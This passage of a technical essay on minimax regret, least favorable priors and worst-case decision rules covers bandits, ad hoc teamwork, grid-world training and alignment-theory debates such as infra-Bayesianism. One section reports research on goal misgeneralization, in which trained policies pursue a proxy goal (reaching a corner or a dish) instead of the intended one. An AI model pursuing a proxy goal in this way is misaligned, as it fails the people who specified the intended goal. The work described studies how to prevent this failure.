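In a *two-armed bandit*, a policy repeatedly chooses between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave each probability an independent Beta prior and searched for the pair of priors under which the Bayes policy has the highest average regret. When each round's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's, the worst pair is approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8) for both arms. This prior is close to uniform, with slightly more weight near 0 and 1. Regret tends to be high when the two priors have the same mean, because the policy has no initial reason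 to prefer either arm.

The parameters rise with the number of arms and the weight on future rewards, which concentrates the priors around 1/2. Like the Beta priors that depended on the number of trials, these priors are therefore hard to interpret as beliefs about how often an arm gives a reward.

In the last experiment, environments had five states and two actions, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. The set of possible environments was infinite, which made cutting impractical. The researchers instead alternated small updates to the policy and the prior, with no guarantee of reaching a minimax solution. They tested the resulting policy on six priors, including the uniform prior, the worst prior they had found, and one that put all its probability on a standard test environment. They judged it more robust across the six than the policies they had trained specifically for the uniform prior and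 the worst prior. This comparison is more informative than the one with 16 environments, where the result followed from the definition of a minimax policy.

### Infinitely many environments

Kleine Buening and colleagues left open whether the equality holds for infinite families of priors, such as the one in their last experiment. In that family, the transition probabilities for each state and action are drawn independently from *Dirichlet* distributions, which generalize Beta distributions to more than two outcomes.

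In *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024) prove the equality for a compact set of environments when regret is bounded and each policy's regret is a continuous function of the environment. The adversary may use any prior on the set, and the chooser may mix policies. These conditions hold when there are finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed number of steps, because the possible transition probabilities form a compact set and every policy's return is a polynomial in them.

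For the Dirichlet family alone, the answer is no in general, as a version of the door problem shows. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the probabilities of finding a prize behind each door, where both can take any value from 0 to 1. A Dirichlet prior can come as close as one likes to making $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ certain, so no policy can guarantee an average regret below 1/2. But if the two probabilities are independent with means $m_1 \ge m_2$, then

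$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta_1,\theta_2)] - m_1 \;\le\; (m_1+m_2-m_1m_2) - m_1 \;=\; m_2(1-m_1) \;\le\; \tfrac14.$$

The left side is the average regret of always opening door 1. Under any independent prior, some policy therefore has an average regret of at most 1/4, so one side of the equality is 1/2 and the other is at most 1/4. A prior that divides its weight equally between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ makes the two sides equal, but it also makes the doors dependent. For the same reason, Beta(0.8, 0.8) is the worst prior only among independent Beta priors.

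Bongole and colleagues use the equality to turn bounds on average regret into bounds on worst-case regret. If some policy achieves average regret of at most $K$ for every prior, the worst prior cannot force more than $K$, so mixed policies can bring the worst-case regret down to $K$ or arbitrarily close to it. For a bandit with $k$ arms, finitely many environments and rewards between 0 and 1, posterior sampling gives such a bound after $T$ rounds:

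$$K = \sqrt{\tfrac12\, k\, T \log k}.$$

With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 339, or 0.034 per round. It exceeds the known lower bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log k}$. Similar bounds hold for two other kinds of bandit. The bound grows as $d\sqrt{T\log T}$ when each action is a list of $d$ numbers and the average reward is linear in them. It grows as $\sqrt{kT\log N}$ when the policy observes a new situation before each choice and there are $N$ possible environments.

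These bounds show that a policy with low worst-case regret exists, but they don't identify it. Posterior sampling meets the bound when its prior is the one that generates the environments. The argument does not show that posterior sampling with one fixed prior does equally well in the worst environment.

### Unknown partners

An environment can also include other agents. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train policies to cooperate with partners they were not trained with. Each combination of partners is a context, and one context pairs the policy with a copy of itself. If there are finitely many training partners, the finite theorem again gives the equality.

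Their first test is a prisoner's dilemma of three rounds. In each round, both players receive 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player receives 5 and the other receives 0. The training partners follow nine simple rules, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. These are the results with the training partners:

| Training method | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
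|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the lowest return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimize the highest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Uniform distribution over partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Copies of itself only | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 |

Each of the first three methods does best on the measure it optimizes. Training only with copies does worse on all three measures than choosing moves at random.

Villin and colleagues then tested the policies with 512 new partners who behaved similarly to the training partners. The minimax-regret policy's maximum regret rose from 3.79 to 4.35, which was still the lowest of the policies tested. Their theory bounds this increase by $\varepsilon T^2 \rho$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the new partners' behavior differs from that of the training partners, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\rho$ is the largest reward in one round. Here the bound is $0.5 \times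 9 \times 5 = 22.5$, but no player can earn more than 15 in three rounds, so the theory does not explain why the policy did well with the new partners.

In the second test, two players cook and deliver soup in a simulated kitchen, and each delivery earns 20. The trainers had ten training partners and tested the policies with a separate group of ten. The table gives averages over three training runs and two kitchens, with standard errors for the regrets:

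| Training method | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the lowest return | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 ± 10.1 |
| Minimize the highest regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 ± 28.4 |
| Uniform distribution over partners | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 ± 14.0 |
| Copies of itself only | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 ± 11.6 |

Both worst-case methods did better than the uniform distribution, but their highest regrets were too close to distinguish with three runs. On a separate set of standard test scenarios, maximizing the lowest return gave a highest regret of 118.0, compared with 187.1 for minimizing regret, possibly because regret is harder to estimate. Estimating it requires the best achievable return with each set of partners, and Villin and colleagues approximated that return by training a separate policy for every scenario.

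Even with the training partners, maximizing the lowest return gave a higher average return (266.9) than training on the uniform distribution (209.7). A Bayes policy for the uniform distribution would have the highest possible average with these partners, so training on that distribution fell well short of finding one. Training on the changing distribution found a better policy within the same number of steps. Some of the advantage of worst-case training in this experiment may therefore come from more efficient learning rather than from the minimax standard.

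### When a policy can see its environment

In the door problem, the robot has to give up some return in one environment to gain return in the other. It no longer has to do this if it can observe which environment it is in, because it can then act optimally in each. A single policy that uses this observation is optimal in both environments, so the minimax regret is zero.

If some policy is optimal in every environment, exact minimax regret and exact Bayes with a full-support prior select the same policies. Minimax regret selects the policies with zero worst-case regret, and a policy has zero worst-case regret only if it is optimal in every environment. A Bayes policy for a full-support prior must also be optimal in every environment, since any shortfall would lower its average performance.

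Training finds only approximate solutions, and a nearly optimal average return guarantees much less than a nearly minimal highest regret. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. If a policy's average return under the prior $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, its regret in environment $\theta$ can still be as high as $\varepsilon/\pi(\theta)$. A policy within 0.01 of the best average can therefore fail completely in environments with a total weight of 0.01. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 in each of a million equally likely environments would require an average within one ten-millionth of the best. But if a policy's highest regret is within 0.01 of its minimum of zero, the policy is within 0.01 of the best return in every environment and under every distribution.

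*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies this difference to *goal misgeneralization*, a failure in which a trained policy remains capable in new environments but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. In the paper's main example, a mouse should find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner during training, a policy that goes to the corner earns nearly as much reward as one that looks for the cheese.

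Going to the corner is a *proxy goal*. A maze, or *level*, is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *$C$-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. A share $\alpha$ of levels during training and a larger share $\beta$ after deployment are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

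**Average return.** Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a share $\beta$ of deployment levels. If returns are between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, but in deployment it is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal. One such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in every level and falls more than $C$ short on the true goal in the distinguishing levels. In training, it loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. In deployment, its average loss is more than $\beta C$, which is 0.76 if $\beta = 0.95$ and $C = 0.8$.

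**Minimax regret.** Every policy whose highest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has an average return in deployment within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The minimum is zero because the policy observes its level, so the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level and hence on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every distribution of levels has a highest regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

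The first theorem shows that a bad policy can count as nearly optimal, but not that training will find it. The second assumes that the adversary always finds the level with the highest regret. If the adversary can miss the highest regret by up to $\eta$, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon + \eta$. An adversary that never finds the rare levels where the mouse fails can have an $\eta$ close to 1, which leaves almost no guarantee. Reaching a small $\varepsilon$ therefore requires very precise optimization under average return and a thorough search for failures under minimax regret.

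### Training in grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three kinds of randomly generated maze on a 13 × 13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. They tested the trained policies on 256 levels, most of them distinguishing.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which domain randomization worked |
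|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, domain randomization still produced policies that did well in non-distinguishing levels but often followed the proxy goal in distinguishing levels. Much longer training made the policies slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish, as one would expect if part of the problem is imprecise optimization.

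The study compared domain randomization with two forms of environment design. *Robust prioritized level replay* draws levels from the original training distribution, estimates the policy's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. *ACCEL* also makes small random changes to the kept levels and adds the changed versions that have high estimated regret. In the main experiments, these changes could move walls or the mouse but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

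Each method used one of two estimates of regret. The practical estimate subtracts the policy's current average return in a level from the highest return recorded there during training. The other uses the exact best possible return, which is feasible to calculate in small mazes but not in most real problems.

In most cases, environment design raised the share of distinguishing levels in training and prevented goal misgeneralization where domain randomization did not. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of environment design worked when 1 percent of the original levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the exact calculation was very robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 percent. Replay with the practical estimate was the least robust form of environment design overall. When the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the methods could not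 find any there, but ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its changes to levels could move the cheese away from the corner.

The main exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels in this maze have few chests, so a policy rarely earns a high return in them by chance. If the policy has never opened a chest in a level, its highest and current returns there are both zero, so the practical estimate of regret is also zero. The adversary then treats a level where the policy fails completely the same as one it has mastered.

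Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect environment design to improve as AI systems become more capable, because such systems should be better at finding levels with high regret. The Keys and Chests result suggests that this depends on measuring regret well, since ACCEL's wider search appears to have made the bad estimates more harmful. The researchers also assume that the trainer can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The second assumption may be harder to meet in practice, because designers are more likely to specify rewards wrongly for situations they rarely consider.

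### Policies that are weak outside the worst environments

The guarantee for minimax regret weakens when the policy cannot fully see its environment. Suppose the robot with two doors may also face a third environment, in which a sign shows where the prize is. There is no sign in the first two environments, so any policy still has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of them. Here are two policies:

| Policy | Prize behind door 1, no sign | Prize behind door 2, no sign | Sign |
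|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random, ignoring any sign | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Choose at random, but follow a sign | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both policies are minimax, although the second dominates the first. The least favorable prior puts zero weight on the environment with the sign, so a policy can be Bayes under that prior and still be inadmissible. Once the regret in that environment has fallen to 1/2, the adversary gains nothing by choosing it, so training may never teach the robot to follow signs.

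Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a general bound for this case. The average return in deployment falls short of the best available by at most $\varepsilon$ plus the difference between the minimax regret and the lowest average regret achievable in deployment. If every deployment environment has a sign, this difference is 1/2, which is exactly how much the first policy loses.

Villin and colleagues observed a similar weakness when they maximized the lowest return in the prisoner's dilemma. The worst partner always defects, so the adversary trained the policy mostly against that partner. The policy learned to defect but did not learn what to do after a partner cooperates. Another policy could keep the same lowest return of 3 and improve the average return. Villin and colleagues suggest that it could also improve the highest regret, but it could not. To guarantee a return of 3, a policy must keep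 defecting for as long as its partner does. Two copies of it will therefore defect in all three rounds and earn 3 each, while two cooperating copies would earn 12 each, which makes the regret 9. Only a policy with a lower worst return can avoid this regret.

The weakness in the door problem can be fixed without raising the highest regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a *lexicographic* refinement of minimax regret, similar to one that Michael Beukman and colleagues proposed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). A lexicographic rule applies criteria in order, using each later one only to break ties. With finitely many environments, one such rule first minimizes the highest regret. Among the policies that tie, it minimizes the second-highest regret, then the third-highest, and so on. In the door problem, it selects the policy that follows the sign.

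A policy chosen by this rule is always admissible. If another policy dominated it, none of that policy's regrets would be higher and at least one would be lower. With both lists of regrets sorted from highest to lowest, the dominating policy would have the lower value at the first place where they differ, so the rule would have chosen it instead. In practice, estimated regrets almost never tie exactly, so a trainer has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore.

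Another repair is to stop the adversary from abandoning any environment completely. In the cooking experiments, Villin and colleagues made the adversary choose a random scenario 5 percent of the time, so that they could keep estimating returns in all of them. If one does this with regret and finitely many environments, the trainer in effect minimizes

$$0.95\,\max_\theta g(\theta,\delta) + 0.05\,\bar g(\delta),$$

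where $\bar g(\delta)$ is the policy's average regret under equal weights. Any policy that minimizes this sum exactly is admissible, because a dominating policy would have a lower average and no higher maximum. The highest regret may rise slightly above the minimax value, but by at most 1/19 of the resulting reduction in average regret. This is easier to implement than a lexicographic rule, but it protects rare environments only weakly. With a million environments, each receives a guaranteed weight of one in 20 million, so an approximate solution can still fail completely in many of them.

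## Whether an implicit prior justifies a worst-case choice

Someone who picks the policy with the lowest worst-case risk may have to defend it to a colleague who thinks decisions should rest on probabilities. The theorems suggest an argument that could satisfy both of them:

1. The chosen policy is minimax.
2. Every minimax policy is a Bayes policy for some prior.
3. It is rational to choose a Bayes policy for a prior.
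4. The choice is therefore rational.

An implicit prior is a weak justification for a worst-case choice because nobody has to believe the prior. The prior's existence shows that no other policy does better in every context, but the same is true of many policies with much higher worst-case risks. Better defenses of worst-case choice rely on a set of priors, a limit on acceptable losses, or evidence that an opponent will pick the context.

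### Picking a policy and picking a prior

Whether a policy is minimax depends on the list of contexts, on how the chooser compares losses between them, and on whether the chooser counts losses or regrets. Someone who disputes any of these can reject the argument without considering the prior. A chooser who works with trained policies or measured scores also rarely finds an exact minimax policy, but this is less serious because, in a finite problem, a nearly minimax policy is also nearly Bayes. If a policy's worst-case risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum $V$, its average risk under the least favorable prior is at most $V+\varepsilon$, and no policy has an average risk below $V$ under that prior.

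A minimax policy is Bayes for some prior if there are finitely many contexts, the chooser can mix policies freely, and losses have a lower bound. Without mixing, R is minimax but not Bayes for any prior, so a chooser who picks R has to justify the choice in some other way.

*On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) makes the stronger claim that, in finite problems, picking an admissible algorithm is equivalent to picking a prior and minimizing average risk under it. This would be right if each admissible policy were Bayes for exactly one prior and each prior had exactly one Bayes policy. The guessing problem with squared error meets this condition, because the choice $a$ is Bayes only when A has probability $1-a$, and it is then the only Bayes choice.

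In the example with P and Q, the claim fails in both directions. P is Bayes for every probability of A from 4/7 to 1, so choosing P does not determine a prior. At exactly 4/7, P, Q and all their mixtures are Bayes, so that prior does not determine a policy. The minimax mixture is Bayes only for this prior, and someone who adopts the prior must still decide how often to use P.

Van Rooyen bases the claim on a theorem that a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some prior. The theorem is correct only if the prior is required to have full support.

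### A prior that nobody believes

A chooser who believes the prior can easily defend the Bayes policy, because it has the lowest expected loss under that prior. But a least favorable prior is derived from the losses, not from evidence about the contexts. The least favorable prior for estimating a success probability under squared error even changes with the number of trials. Someone with two tasks may therefore need two different beliefs about the same contexts to defend both choices.

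Suppose the first task offers P and Q, with losses (0, 8) and (6, 0). A second task in the same context offers P₂ and Q₂, with losses (0, 6) and (8, 0). The least favorable probability of A is 4/7 for the first task and 3/7 for the second. In each task the minimax mixture has an expected loss of 24/7 in both contexts, so the two mixtures together have an expected loss of 48/7, or about 6.86.

Choosing Q in the first task and P₂ in the second loses exactly 6 in either context. Solving each task separately by minimax therefore loses more than necessary in both contexts. The first mixture is Bayes only if A has probability 4/7, and the second only if A has probability 3/7. No single prior supports both, so by the finite theorem some other combination must do better in every context.

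A defender can reply that the chooser should have treated the two tasks as one problem. Q with P₂ is then the minimax choice, and it is Bayes for every probability of A between 3/7 and 4/7. This works, but the right choice in each task depends on the other task, so the chooser has to know in advance every task that will share the context. A chooser who keeps one full-support prior can decide the tasks separately, and no other combination will dominate the result. A prior recalculated for each task does not provide this practical advantage.

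The argument also supports too many policies. In a finite problem that allows mixing, every admissible policy is Bayes for some prior, so replacing "minimax" with "admissible" in the first two steps gives the same conclusion about P, which can lose 8. An implicit prior is therefore no reason to prefer the worst-case policy to other admissible policies.

The least favorable prior is special only in being unusually bad for the chooser, not in being unusually likely, so a defender can't justify relying on it by calling it special. A defender might reply more modestly that the argument was only meant to show that the choice is permissible. The argument does show that no other policy has lower risk in every context, which matters to a chooser who would otherwise have taken R when mixing was possible. But then "rational" in the conclusion means no more than this, and the chooser could have checked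 it by comparing risks, without mentioning a prior.

### Using the prior as an audit

An implicit prior can still be useful to someone who does not believe it. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi treat a prior as a preference ranking of policies by average risk, with lower risk preferred. On this reading, the weights describe how the chooser trades off risks between contexts, so the chooser does not have to defend them as beliefs.

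They use the idea to combine several experts' policies. If the priors of two groups of experts both rank one policy above another, the combined prior should too. They prove that a rule with this property must take a weighted average of the priors of the highest-ranked experts present. For example, suppose one expert chooses P and has a prior that gives A a probability of 0.8, while another chooses Q and has a prior that gives A 0.4. With equal weights the average is 0.6, so the combined choice is P.

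This requires knowing the experts' priors, which their choices may not reveal. An expert who chooses P could equally well give A a probability of 0.58. The average would then be 0.49, and the combined choice would be Q.

An evaluator can use the prior in a similar way to audit a worst-case choice, by finding the weights that support the policy and asking whether they are reasonable. Suppose a health agency wants to estimate how common a rare disease is from 10,000 patients, using the minimax rule under squared error. With that many patients, the implicit prior puts most of its weight on about half of all people having the disease. The agency should reject this estimate because the prior contradicts what it already knows, that the disease is rare.

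The evaluator has to look at all the supporting priors, because one may look absurd while another does not. With a single trial, for example, a two-point prior and a Beta prior support the same minimax estimate. Even if the only supporting prior is absurd, the policy may perform well. The minimax estimate of a normal mean between −1 and 1 is supported by a prior that puts all its probability on the two endpoints, but the estimate's risk is lower in the middle than at the ends. Someone who expects the mean to be near 0 should look at the risk there before rejecting the estimate.

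If the evaluator finds a supporting prior and is willing to adopt it, the policy has an ordinary Bayesian justification, and the worst-case rule was only a way of finding the policy. A prior close to the supporting one can be enough. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.6 prefers P, which averages 3.2, but the minimax mixture averages only 0.23 more. This person can get the mixture's guarantee by accepting a slightly worse average.

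### Worst cases without a single prior

One can also defend worst-case choice by denying that a rational chooser must have a single prior. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No prior fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite.

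In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility*, a rule that allows such choices. The chooser has a set of priors $\Gamma$ and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. It is 2/3 for black or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow. The rule therefore produces both choices.

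Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences. A standard axiom says that mixing each of two options with the same third option must not change their ranking, but Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option's result is certain. They also require that a random choice between two equally good options be at least as good as either one. Someone who accepts these axioms has a direct argument that the rule is rational, while Ellsberg's example only describes what people choose.

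Applied to risks, the rule is

$$\min_\delta \max_{\pi\in\Gamma} r(\pi,\delta).$$

Statisticians call this *$\Gamma$-minimax*. The rule reduces to ordinary minimax when $\Gamma$ contains every prior, and to the Bayes rule when $\Gamma$ contains only one.

The rule can justify R even though no single prior can. Suppose the chooser must pick P, Q or R and thinks the probability of A is between 0.4 and 0.7. The highest average loss over this range is 4.8 for P, 4.2 for Q and 4 for R, so the rule selects R. It does so for any range that extends below 1/2 and above 2/3. If the range is 0.45 to 0.6, the highest average losses are 4.4, 3.6 and 4, and the rule selects Q. The chooser therefore has to defend the range, and new information that narrows it can change the choice.

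Critics say that nobody can give exact limits for such a range. If the limits are vague, one could weight each prior by how plausible it is, which would turn the set back into a single prior. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, reply that some limits are exact. In the Monty Hall game, for example, the host never opens the door that hides the prize, so that event has probability exactly 0. This answer works when the limits come from the rules of a game, but not when someone has to explain why a range ends at 0.7 instead of 0.65.

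The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a different compromise in 1952. Their chooser has a prior $\pi_0$ but doesn't fully trust it, and so sets a cap $C$ on the worst-case risk:

$$\min_\delta r(\pi_0,\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_\theta r(\theta,\delta)\le C.$$

This is a *restricted Bayes* rule. Suppose the chooser can mix P and Q, thinks A and B are equally likely, and caps the expected loss in each context at 4. Q has the lowest average loss, 3, but it loses 6 in A. The best mixture within the cap uses P with probability 1/3. It loses 4 in A and about 2.67 in B, for an average of about 3.33.

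This mixture is also Bayes for the prior that gives A a probability of 4/7. Here that number has a clear interpretation, since

$$\tfrac47 = \tfrac67\times\tfrac12 + \tfrac17\times 1.$$

The implicit prior puts a weight of 6/7 on the chooser's actual belief and 1/7 on certainty that the context is A, where the cap takes effect. Lowering the cap by a small amount raises the average loss by 1/6 of that amount, the ratio of the second weight to the first.

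If the chooser cannot mix policies, any cap on expected loss of at least 4 but less than 6 leaves R as the only acceptable policy. The chooser then has to defend the cap, perhaps by showing that a larger expected loss would break a contract. This is usually easier than defending a prior that nobody holds, and it makes clear what the chooser is protecting.

### Plans that change after evidence

Bayesians object that a chooser with a set of priors may make a plan and then abandon it no matter what they observe. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, the chooser predicts whether $Y$ will be 0 or 1 and loses 1 if wrong. The chooser knows that $Y=1$ has probability 2/3 and will first see a signal $X$, also 0 or 1, but knows nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related.

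Before seeing the signal $X$, the best worst-case plan is to predict 1 whatever $X$ is. Its expected loss is 1/3 under every distribution the chooser considers possible. Now suppose the signal is 0. The probability that $Y$ is 1 could then be anything from 0, if $X$ always equals $Y$, to 1, if $X$ is always the opposite of $Y$. A chooser who now minimizes the worst case therefore predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an expected loss of 1/2. The same happens if the signal is 1.

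The chooser can foresee all this and would accept a loss of up to 1/6 to avoid seeing the signal. A chooser with a single prior never has this problem, because the plan that was best beforehand is still best after updating on an observation.

Grünwald and Halpern answer that the two calculations describe games against different opponents. In one game, a bookie picks the distribution before anyone sees the signal, and predicting 1 is the right strategy both before and after the signal arrives. In the other, the bookie picks the distribution after seeing the signal, and randomizing is right at both times. The signal may help the bookie more than the chooser in this second game. On this account, the chooser's mistake is to switch games halfway through.

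This removes the contradiction, but a chooser without an opponent still has to decide which game to play. The first is the natural choice, because looking at the signal does not change the relation between $X$ and $Y$. The chooser should then keep to the original plan, even though a new worst-case calculation gives a different answer.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoid the conflict by restricting the allowed sets of distributions. Their condition, *rectangularity*, requires the set to contain every distribution formed by combining a distribution for the signal with conditional distributions for $Y$, each taken from any member of the set. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, any policy that is minimax after each observation is also minimax beforehand.

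In the example, however, making the set rectangular means adding every possible joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, which discards the only useful information available, that $Y=1$ has probability 2/3. The best plan beforehand is then also to randomize, with an expected loss of 1/2, so the chooser becomes consistent.

The objection matters most when the chooser can reconsider. An engineer who installs a fixed program chooses the whole policy before any observation, and the program will not recalculate the worst case after deployment. If the system instead replans after every observation, the designer has to decide how it will update.

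### Two positions in alignment theory

AI alignment researchers disagree about whether an ideal agent needs a prior. Abram Demski argues in *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018) that complete class theorems give Bayesian decision theory a better foundation than the usual arguments. Those arguments show that someone could exploit an agent with inconsistent beliefs or preferences through a series of bets or trades. Demski objects that the bets are hypothetical and asks why an agent that will never face them should care.

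A complete class theorem instead gives the agent a better option. Suppose an agent is considering an action worth 2 in each of two possible worlds, while two other actions are worth (1, 10) and (10, 1). The first action is like R. A coin flip between the other two has an expected value of 5.5 in both worlds, so the agent has a reason to switch whatever it believes about which world it is in. Demski covers only finite problems and says that the case for Bayesianism is weaker in unbounded ones.

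*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) objects that the theorem assumes the agent has a utility function. Demski sketches a way to start with only a ranking of options within each world and derive the utilities from it. He also treats measurement errors as part of the world, which removes the assumption that the agent knows how likely each observation is.

The inspection problem shows a drawback of treating errors this way. If every combination of a lot and a sample is a separate context, every inspection policy is admissible. Even a policy that accepts a lot only when both sampled units are defective is admissible, because any other policy does worse than that one in at least one combination. The theorem still holds, but it no longer rules out policies that the original version excludes.

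A commenter, jessicata, raised a more basic objection. The theorem shows that an admissible choice can be described as maximizing a weighted sum, but this may be "a rationalization rather than the actual generation procedure". Her example was Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of each party's gain over a fallback. If we treat contexts A and B as the parties, with fallback losses of 6 in A and 8 in B, Nash bargaining uses P and Q with probability 1/2 each. The minimax rule uses P with probability 3/7, and the restricted Bayes rule in the earlier example uses it with probability 1/3. All three mixtures have the same implicit prior, 4/7 on A, so the prior cannot explain why a chooser picked one mixture over the others. Demski largely agreed and said he would like to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy suggests.

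*Infra-Bayesianism* is an alternative motivated by a different problem. Standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. An agent in the real world cannot meet this condition, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain more complex agents. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by the pseudonymous Diffractor, presents the theory and credits Vanessa Kosoy with almost all of its ideas.

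An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the environment. For example, it might specify that every other digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the remaining digits open. Formally, the hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent maximizes its lowest expected reward over the set. The agent can still have a prior over hypotheses. It assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open, so if a hypothesis limits the probability of some disaster, the agent does not plan for that disaster alone.

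The theory also changes how the agent updates, so that it keeps to its plans. In Diffractor's example, the agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in and assigns them no probabilities. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the agent must plan without randomizing, the best worst-case plan is always to say "tails", which guarantees an average of at least 0.5.

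Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only the rewards still available, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so they tie. The infra-Bayesian agent also counts what its plan would have earned, on average, from the tails it did not see:

| Environment | Expected reward from tails | Total if it says "heads" | Total if it says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
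| REVERSE HEADS | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | 0.25 | 0.50 |

It therefore says "tails", as planned. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the value of a return $f$ under each member of the set as

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b,$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is its weight and $b$ is the value from branches that observation has ruled out. The same bookkeeping would keep the chooser in the prediction example to the plan of always predicting 1. In return, the agent has to care about rewards in situations that it knows did not occur. Someone who thinks that a buyer holding two sound units should ignore what would have happened with two defective ones will find this hard to accept.

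In a finite problem with free mixing, a worst-case policy has an implicit prior, so no other policy does better in every world. Diffractor also announces a version of the complete class theorem for infra-Bayesian agents. The two positions mainly disagree about problems where the agent cannot list every context. In those problems, a prior over the listed contexts may make the agent confident in something false. A set of partial hypotheses reduces this danger but does not remove it, because the guarantee still covers only environments that fit one of the hypotheses.

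Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple repeated choices with finitely many outcomes. It behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent when each hypothesis contains only one distribution. When some of the uncertainty had no probabilities attached, it had lower worst-case regret than the standard agents they tested. This shows that the method can run on small problems, but it is a weak argument for worst-case choice because the test rewards the kind of caution the agent is designed to have.

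### Whether anyone chooses the context

Worst-case theories often describe an adversary who picks the context, even when there isn't one. Diffractor calls this adversary "Murphy" and notes that an agent with no real adversary will do better than its guarantee. Grünwald and Halpern likewise say that most decision makers do not face a bookie who wants to hurt them.

Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) use the same device in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*. Their method could help a doctor choose a treatment when a measurement such as cholesterol may vary by up to $\varepsilon$. It picks the treatment whose worst outcome within that range is best. They describe the variation as an opponent's move but say this is only a technical way to obtain a guarantee. They also prove that the guaranteed outcome is never better than the best outcome without variation, and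 that it never improves as $\varepsilon$ grows. A doctor who sets $\varepsilon$ too high may therefore reject the best treatment to guard against very unlikely changes.

When there is a real opponent, the worst case can be what the chooser expects to happen. Suppose an attacker gains whatever the chooser loses, and knows the policy's probabilities but not the result of any random draw. Against this attacker, Q loses 6, P loses 8, and the minimax mixture loses 24/7 on average. A Bayesian who expects this attacker will choose the mixture because it has the lowest expected loss. This choice follows from the Bayesian's beliefs about how the context will depend on the policy, so it doesn't need an implicit prior that nobody holds.

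Most cases fall somewhere in between. Let $q$ be the probability that such an attacker picks the context, and suppose that otherwise A and B are equally likely. If the chooser uses P with probability $w$, where $w$ is at most 3/7, the expected loss is

$$6q(1-w) + (1-q)(3+w) = 3 + 3q + (1-7q)\,w.$$

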